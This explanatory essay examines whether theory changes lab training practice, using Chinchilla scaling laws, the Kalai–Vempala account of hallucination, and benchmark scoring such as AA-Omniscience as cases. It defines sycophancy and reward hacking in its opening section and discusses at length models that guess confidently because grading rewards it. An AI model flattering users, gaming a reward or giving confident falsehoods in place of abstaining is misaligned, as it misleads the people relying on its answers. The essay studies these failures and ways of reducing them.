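# Do theoretical explanations of model failures change how AI labs train models?

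## What counts as a theory of a model failure, and what counts as a lab acting on it?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta turn these networks into chatbots, and into agents that write software or operate a computer. These products share some persistent faults. Hallucination is confidently stating a plausible falsehood. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Reward hacking is scoring well on the training reward without doing what the designers wanted. Memorization is storing particular training examples well enough to reproduce them.

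Researchers have offered explanations for all of these, some mathematical and some experimental. An explanation counts as theoretical when it describes a mechanism precisely enough to predict when the failure will appear and what would reduce it. For example, a theory of flattery would predict how much flattery a given set of human ratings would produce and which change to the ratings would remove it. The claim that models flatter people because people like flattery is too imprecise to count.

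A lab can act on such an explanation, though labs have mostly worked without one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mature theory is coming but concede that for now "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Their exceptions include rules for allocating computing power and for carrying settings over from small models to large ones.

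### How labs make a model

Work begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. At this stage, an explanation could change which texts the lab uses, how it filters them, how many times a passage may recur, how large the model is or how long it trains. Some of these decisions are very detailed. For the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its training recipes, adds two further stages in *Olmo 3* (2025),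 "midtraining" and an extension that lets the model handle longer documents.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. An explanation of a failure could change what those examples show, such as whether any admit ignorance. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The standard reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and predicts that a person will prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is a curve rising from 0 to 1. A lab could also change who compares the answers and what instructions they get.

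Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable. With human comparisons behind the scores, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started as. The KL divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)$ over the new model's answers, measures how far its output distribution has moved. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. A theory of what goes wrong when a model is trained to maximize an imperfect score could therefore lead a lab to change the score, the value of $\beta$ or when it stops training. Labs rarely publish $\beta$, but Ai2's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a value of 0.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose reward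 came from automatic checks of the answers.

Labs use different training pipelines. For Llama 3, Meta chose direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, because it found more complex reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trains a single model to match the specialists' outputs. A training change recommended for one of these pipelines needs some adapting before another lab can use it.

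Labs also evaluate models throughout this process. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators can also measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and abstention, which is how often it declines to answer. They have to watch for contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions or answers appear in the training data and inflate scores. Developers train several candidates, compare them and pick one, so a new scoring rule can change which version they release even if the training method stays the same. At release, many labs publish a system card, which reports the model's tests and known failures. An explanation of a failure could affect what the lab discloses at this stage, or whether it delays the launch.

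### Theorems, fitted laws and tested mechanisms

A theorem derives its conclusion from stated assumptions. DeepSeek-V4 contains a small example. An existing design for passing signals between layers made training numerically unstable when engineers stacked many layers, because each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix and the growth can compound. DeepSeek restricted those matrices to ones with no negative entries, whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such a matrix cannot lengthen the vector it multiplies, and neither can a product of such matrices, so this part of the network cannot amplify the signal however many layers it has. The guarantee is exact, but it holds only under its assumptions, and training can still go wrong for other reasons.

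A fitted law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements. Simon and colleagues liken such laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, which described planets and gases accurately before anyone could derive them. Engineers can get a number directly from a fitted law, but the law may fail outside the range of the data it was fitted to. The remaining kind of explanation is a mechanism that researchers test by experiment. They change the suspected cause, hold the rest of the training fixed and see whether the failure grows or shrinks. This gives good evidence about causes in the models they trained, which are often much smaller than the ones labs sell.

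### Recognizing adoption

A lab can act on an explanation in four steps: acknowledge it, by citing it or conceding the mechanism; measure the failure in its own models; change its evaluations to penalize the failure; and change its training. A lab may stop at any step or take them out of order. The effort varies widely, from writing a one-sentence citation to developing a new training recipe, which can take months of computing and may damage other abilities.

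Even when training does change, outsiders have trouble saying why, because labs keep much of their training process secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, reported an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data and computing among the most opaque areas. The two averages are not strictly comparable, since the index added new indicators and companies that year. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because the figures inform competitors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the figures for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year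 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Outsiders can conclude from this that something changed at OpenAI, but they can't tell from the loss curve what it was.

Models usually improve for several reasons at once. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years, at small scale. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. A lab that adopts a theorist's advice in the same release as a cleaner dataset will struggle to separate the two effects. A lab's researchers may also publish a theory that rationalizes a change their colleagues had already made by trial and error.

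Four tests help separate influence from coincidence. The explanation should predate the change. The change should be as specific as the prescription; if the prescription is a particular penalty, a lab's statement that "we improved our data" is weak evidence. The lab should give the explanation as its reason. No simpler cause, such as falling costs or a public embarrassment, should explain the change equally well. Few cases will clearly pass all four tests, and a specific, well-dated change can be better evidence than a citation unaccompanied by any change, even if the lab gives no reason for what it did.

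Documents also differ in how well they show what a lab did and why. Released code and detailed technical reports rank highest because they record what the lab ran. System cards come next, since they describe tests well but usually give little detail about training. Post-mortems, which labs write after something has gone wrong, can name the exact change at fault, but the lab has an interest in how the failure is explained. Statements by staff may explain why a lab made a change, but they are hard to check. Outside measurement ranks last as evidence of what a lab did or why, though it is often the best evidence of whether the model's behaviour improved.

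### Chinchilla as a yardstick

One case passes these tests unusually well. Labs were wasting computing power by building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had fitted a law that said a lab with ten times more computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger and its training text only 1.8 times longer. Labs followed this law, and by early 2022 the largest models had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, while most had seen about 300 billion tokens.

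Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. One took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of computing. Another fixed the computing budget, varied the model's size and located the bottom of the resulting U-shaped curve. The last fitted a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

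$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the cost of a finite model and the third the cost of finite training. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Computing power $C$, in arithmetic operations, is roughly $6ND$. Minimizing the loss for a fixed $C$ gives the condition $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, and from it

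$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are close, both exponents are near one half, and model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in Kaplan's law.

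Hoffmann and colleagues also explained the discrepancy. Training steps normally shrink towards the end of a run, and a model reaches its best loss when that schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for every model, so losses measured partway through a run made short training look worse than it was. This and the small size of most of the earlier models biased the fit towards larger models.

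The law implied that DeepMind could have trained a better model than Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, by using the same computing power on a model with 40 to 70 billion. DeepMind then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same computing power as Gopher and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better than Gopher on 51 of those subjects, tied on 2 and did worse on 4. On the BIG-bench collection, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

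The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of data, and DeepMind had only these two runs at full scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and challenged the third method's confidence intervals, such as 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. The prescription of equal growth did not depend on that fit, because the other two methods also lead to it.

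Labs responded within a year. Meta's *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) described its approach as "inspired by the Chinchilla scaling laws". Its largest model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, that took about $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, slightly fewer than Gopher's $5.76 \times 10^{23}$, so growth in computing power cannot explain the switch to more data. Google stated its reason most plainly. *Gemini* (2023) reported that the team set the token counts of its largest models "following the approach in Hoffmann et al. (2022)". Meta's adoption is stronger evidence than Google's because Google owns DeepMind, where the Chinchilla work was done.

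| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA, largest (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |
| LLaMA, smallest (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 |
| Llama 3, largest (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
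| Llama 3, smallest (2024) | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

Meta completed all four steps for Llama 3. It cited the law and repeated the fixed-budget experiments on its own data. It also extended the method to forecast benchmark scores before the main run, and its forecast for one science benchmark was only slightly low. The fit put the optimum at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. That optimum is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio of 20, so Meta adopted the procedure but not the ratio. The theory was also easy to adopt because following it lowered a loss that every lab already tracked, without requiring more training compute.

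The smaller models in the table depart from the rule on purpose. Touvron and colleagues objected that the rule minimizes the cost of training but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which is lower for smaller models. The rule recommended 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but they found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such overtraining as a deliberate way to get a small model that is cheap to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the cost of running the model to the law. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, and a smaller model gets more attempts for the same money. When the law accounts for these repeated attempts, training well past Chinchilla's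 ratio becomes optimal.

The ratio itself has not stayed constant. In Meta's fit it rises slowly with computing power, while *Skaling* (2026), which uses a newer set of training runs, finds that it falls. Architecture has also changed, and many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that as this fraction shrinks, the best total size grows and the best active size shrinks. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per total parameter, or about 670 per active parameter. DeepMind fitted its law to models without experts, so the law does not settle which figure to compare with 20.

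## Why do language models state falsehoods confidently, according to theory?

The Chinchilla law gave labs a better way to lower the pretraining loss. The leading mathematical theory of hallucination implies that achieving a low pretraining loss causes a model to state falsehoods about at least some kinds of fact.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala began this line of work with a proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which they presented in 2024 at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. Kalai did the work at Microsoft Research and has since joined OpenAI, while Vempala is at Georgia Tech. In September 2025, they generalized the proof with two OpenAI researchers, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also suggested that falsehoods survive post-training because benchmarks reward guessing. On 22 April 2026, *Nature* published a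 revised version online, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on frontier models.

The 2025 preprint opens with an example in which the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

### A floor under the error rate

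Kalai and Vempala argued that a language model that predicts text well will also generate some falsehoods. Suppose someone posts that a friend had a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But when a model generates a new sentence of this kind, it will nearly always describe a lunch that never took place. To predict well, the model has to give such sentences some probability, and it will then generate them at about that rate.

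In this theory, facts like the lunch are arbitrary because no rule lets anyone work out whether an unseen one is true. Arithmetic is systematic, meaning a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers, so the theory gives no statistical reason for errors there.

A good predictor must reserve some probability for arbitrary facts that never appeared in its training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If 50 of a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a training set estimates how often the next true statement will be new to the model.

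The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala proved that, for at least 99% of training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$M$ is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, and Mis is the model's miscalibration. $F/H$ is the ratio of true facts to plausible falsehoods, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The last two terms, which contain $F/H$ and $n$, are tiny for a large corpus. If half of the facts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

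The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contain no errors, that falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. The bound would therefore still hold if a lab removed every error from its training text. It is also about as high as it can be. Kalai and Vempala described a calibrated model that memorizes every fact in its data and spreads the remaining probability evenly over unseen statements, and its error rate is no higher than $M$.

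Many facts appear only once even in a corpus that covers much of the web. Labs remove duplicates when they build training sets, and many unremarkable facts, such as those in the minutes of a public meeting, appear in only one place. In collections that follow a power law, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows.

### From generating statements to checking them

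The 2023 result covered only arbitrary facts and did not account for prompts or the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues replaced it with an argument that covers errors of any kind. They used the language model as a classifier, which sorts statements into valid and invalid, and showed that a model that classifies them poorly must also generate errors.

All plausible statements fall into either a set $V$ of valid ones or a set $E$ of errors. In a hypothetical test, half of the items come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, and the other half are drawn at random from $E$. A classifier labels a statement valid if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and invalid otherwise. It can mistakenly label an error valid or a valid statement invalid.

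- **It accepts an error.** Each error makes up a share $1/|E|$ of the erroneous half of the test. The model generates each accepted error with a probability above $1/|E|$. The share of errors that the classifier accepts is therefore smaller than the probability that the model generates one of them.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** Suppose 10% of real text falls below the threshold. A calibrated model also produces about 10% of its output from below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors.

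Each half of the test counts for half of the classifier's error rate, so adding the two cases and doubling gives

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The miscalibration term $\delta$ is the gap between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the model's error rate must be at least about 20%, minus the corrections. Vempala put the idea roughly as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate" in a talk with the same title as the preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

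The reduction lets researchers apply decades of work on why classifiers fail. One reason is that the model suits the task poorly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models receive words as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Other errors come from questions that no computer can answer in reasonable time, prompts unlike anything in training, or falsehoods in the training text.

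For arbitrary facts, the classifier's error rate can be calculated. Kalai and colleagues treat each fact, such as a person's birthday, as a question with a random answer unrelated to the answers to other questions. If a question's answer is missing from the training data, the trained model cannot depend on it, so the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* can treat the answer as if it were drawn after training. The classifier's error rate on such a question is then one half on average, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Doubling this rate gives one, so the model's overall error rate is at least the share of questions whose answers are missing from the training data, minus the corrections.

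Turing's estimator supplies that share. The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With $N$ training examples and at least $|E_c|$ wrong answers to every question,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

again for at least 99% of training sets. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the data, a pretrained model should err on at least about 20% of birthday facts. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With a billion training examples, the middle two terms lower the bound by about one percentage point, and with a million they lower it by about 12.

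The number of singletons, or birthdays that appear only once in the training data, indicates how many others never appeared at all. The singletons are not the facts that the model gets wrong, since it may well have memorized a birthday from a single obituary. Einstein's birthday appears so often that large models seldom miss it.

### Why pretraining produces calibrated models

Both bounds weaken as miscalibration grows, so the argument depends on pretrained models being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala applied a similar condition to the pieces of information that a model generates, at every level of probability. The 2025 version requires calibration at only one threshold. This requirement is weak, because a model that gave every string the same probability would meet it without having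 learned anything.

Pretraining tends to meet the condition because a mismatch can easily be reduced in a way that lowers the loss. Suppose 60% of real text lies above the threshold but only 50% of the model's output does. Multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a number slightly greater than 1, and shrinking the others to keep the total at 1, would lower the loss. The loss changes at a rate of exactly $\delta$, the gap between the two shares, which is 0.1 in this example. If a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, $\delta$ must be zero at a local minimum of the loss, since otherwise the adjustment would lower the loss further.

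The best-known evidence from a commercial model is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made the match worse. Kalai and Vempala took this as support for their account, in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. The evidence supports their account fairly loosely. A multiple-choice exam, as they pointed out, does not measure the kind of calibration in their theorem, which is infeasible to compute for many models. And although the theorem implies that a model free of errors must be miscalibrated, a miscalibrated model isn't necessarily truthful, since it could be overconfident about everything.

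### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could remove these errors, since a model that answers "I don't know" states nothing false. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle cut hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after post-training to the way benchmarks grade answers.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If wrong answers lost one point, the same guess would average $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ points, and abstaining would score higher. In general, with confidence $p$ and a penalty of $L$ points, a guess averages $p - (1-p)L$ points, which is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$.

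| Penalty for an error | Value of a guess at 40% confidence | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.4 | 75% |
| 9 | −5.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale on which "I don't know" could still score below an answer containing a hallucination.

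OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, the company's benchmark of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost never abstained and got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, the older model leads by two percentage points. If each right answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

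The proof that guessing is always optimal under such grading is simple enough that Kalai and colleagues call it trivial. The more important question is whether benchmark scores influence how labs build models. They could if a lab uses them to choose between candidate versions, or if it grades answers the same way during reinforcement learning. The preprint documents how benchmarks grade answers, but it offers no evidence of how OpenAI or any other lab had used the scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route, arguing that if a reward model gives higher scores to long and confident answers, training will push the language model towards detailed fabrication regardless of how public benchmarks are graded.

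### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. For example, the prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The *Nature* version calls this an open rubric. Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

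Hallucination researchers have long proposed penalties for wrong answers, but evaluators have seldom told the model the penalty. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores best if the penalty is harsh, while one that answers more readily scores best if it is mild, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them. When the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adjust how readily it answers and do best in both cases. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. An auditor can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several confidence thresholds, without asking the model to report its confidence as a number.

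They also want the rule added to mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. They argue that the existing specialized hallucination tests are too few to offset hundreds of benchmarks that reward guessing.

The team tested open rubrics on four frontier models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the accompanying code, they gave the models different instructions about abstaining and graded the answers with SimpleQA's grading prompt. The models had already finished training, so the experiment can't show how training on open rubrics would affect a model.

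Open rubrics are also harder to apply outside benchmarks because users rarely state the stakes. A nurse checking a dose and a student playing a quiz game might type the same question, and neither is likely to specify a penalty for errors. A model trained on open rubrics would still have to infer from context how confident it should be before answering.

### Does the singleton bound describe real models?

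*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tests the theory most directly, by controlling how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. Miao and Kearns first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%, but miscalibration also rose, and the theory subtracts miscalibration from its lower bound on hallucination. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide rather than testing it strictly, because the exact relationship varied with the model and the data.

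They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. The theory also implies that deliberately miscalibrating a model could reduce hallucination, so they repeated a small part of the training data to make the models overconfident about those facts. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination in one model, T5-Small, by about 40% without harming its accuracy. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%.

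This specific training prescription conflicts with the common practice of removing duplicates, which Meta followed for Llama 3. A lab would have reason to hesitate, because the models were tiny by current standards, the best timing depended on their design, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may start inserting the repeated facts where they don't belong. The test also wasn't fully independent, since the published paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers.

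Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theory requires. For example, some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns this will make fewer false statements about what they ate. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged that putting several facts in one document might also lower the minimum hallucination rate. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without the assumption that unseen facts are about equally likely, one of the bound's correction terms grows with the corpus, and for a large enough corpus the bound no longer rules anything out. The paper also separates the question of whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the question of how often it must. Researchers continue to build on the framework. For example, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) adopts its division between arbitrary and systematic facts.

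Invented references are harder for the singleton bound to explain. They are among the most notorious hallucinations, and a US court fined lawyers $5,000 over legal cases that ChatGPT had made up. But a published article usually appears many times online, in bibliographies, indexes and its authors' CVs. Few references are therefore singletons, so the bound predicts few errors. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many details. The 2025 reduction can treat this as a case of a poor model, but it doesn't predict how often references will be wrong unless someone can measure how well the best model of that kind would distinguish real references from fake ones.

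One explanation besides the statistical one is that training data contain falsehoods and go out of date. Kalai and Vempala accept both as causes, but their bound holds even for perfect data about an unchanging world. Another explanation is that models write one token at a time and can begin a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala reply that any probability distribution over whole documents can be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so the format alone is not a statistical cause. The format may still matter for a real network with limited computing power.

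### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from the title that hallucination can't be avoided, though several researchers and journalists have argued that it can't. Any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally produce a false one, but the rate could be negligible. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate because it has only a fixed database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. Consistent with the theorem, this program would be badly calibrated as a model of language.

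Such a program would also be of little use for most questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that abstains avoids the errors but loses some of that range. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes a baseline rate of hallucination as guaranteed, which seems to contradict the counterexample unless the model has to answer. Access to a search engine helps, but under ordinary grading a model still scores better by guessing when the search finds nothing.

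Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues patterns of text and has no internal representation of what it knows, so better incentives can't teach it when to abstain. They propose using a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails the check. They report that this program prevented every false answer in their experiments.

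Part of this objection does not apply to Kalai and colleagues, who trace the origin of hallucination to pretraining and use incentives only to explain why it persists. Kalai and Vempala had also recommended consulting a database of facts, though this works only for claims that the database covers. The objection's claim about internal representations conflicts with studies, cited by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was right. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to abstain as one more pattern of text, but they doubt that it can learn when to abstain. The SimpleQA figures offer some support for both sides, since OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half of the questions but still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

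## Have benchmarks stopped rewarding guesses?

Kalai and colleagues wanted the people who run the main benchmarks to change how they score answers, and doubted that another specialist hallucination test would help. For comparison, they point to chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which a lab could fix with a single test because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores elsewhere. Guessing is harder to fix this way because a model that stops guessing loses points on almost every other test. They also quote the 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, which found that specialist hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

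The nine benchmarks in their survey that gave no credit for "I don't know" test very different skills. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR are multiple-choice exams, while SWE-bench runs a software patch against a set of tests. A language model grades some or all of the answers on three of the nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The grader may occasionally mark a wrong guess as correct, which raises the expected score from guessing slightly further.

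### A test that subtracts wrong answers

On 16 November 2025, ten weeks after the preprint, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released a test of factual knowledge on which wrong answers lose points. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were ambiguous or too easy. Models have to answer from memory, including a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

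The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then sorts the responses into $c$ correct, $i$ incorrect, $p$ partly correct and $a$ abstentions, from which Artificial Analysis calculates two scores:

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

A correct answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all the questions it didn't get right.

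A model can therefore have the highest accuracy and still have a very high hallucination rate. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 tied with xAI's Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But its hallucination rate was 81%, which means that of the 61 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to about 49. Per 100 questions, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus got three fewer right and about 18 fewer wrong than GPT-5.

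| Model, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | about −6 |

GPT-5's rate was 81%, but it gave false answers to about half of all the questions. A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model at launch but still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

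Artificial Analysis reported in its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three of 36 models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The exceptions were Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. This result depends heavily on the questions, which the company had selected to be hard for current models, so it is weak evidence of how often the same models would be wrong in everyday use.

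The size of the penalty is also debatable. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for an error, so that guessing would raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above 33%. Even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions.

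AA-Omniscience partly adopts the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues recommended. Its prompt makes clear that a wrong answer is worse than none, but doesn't specify how large the penalty is. The prompt therefore doesn't settle whether a model that is 40% sure of an answer should give it.

### Does the penalty count in a general ranking?

In January 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience, a specialist hallucination test, to its Intelligence Index, a general ranking that combines a range of tests into a single score. The test has more influence as part of that ranking than it would on its own.

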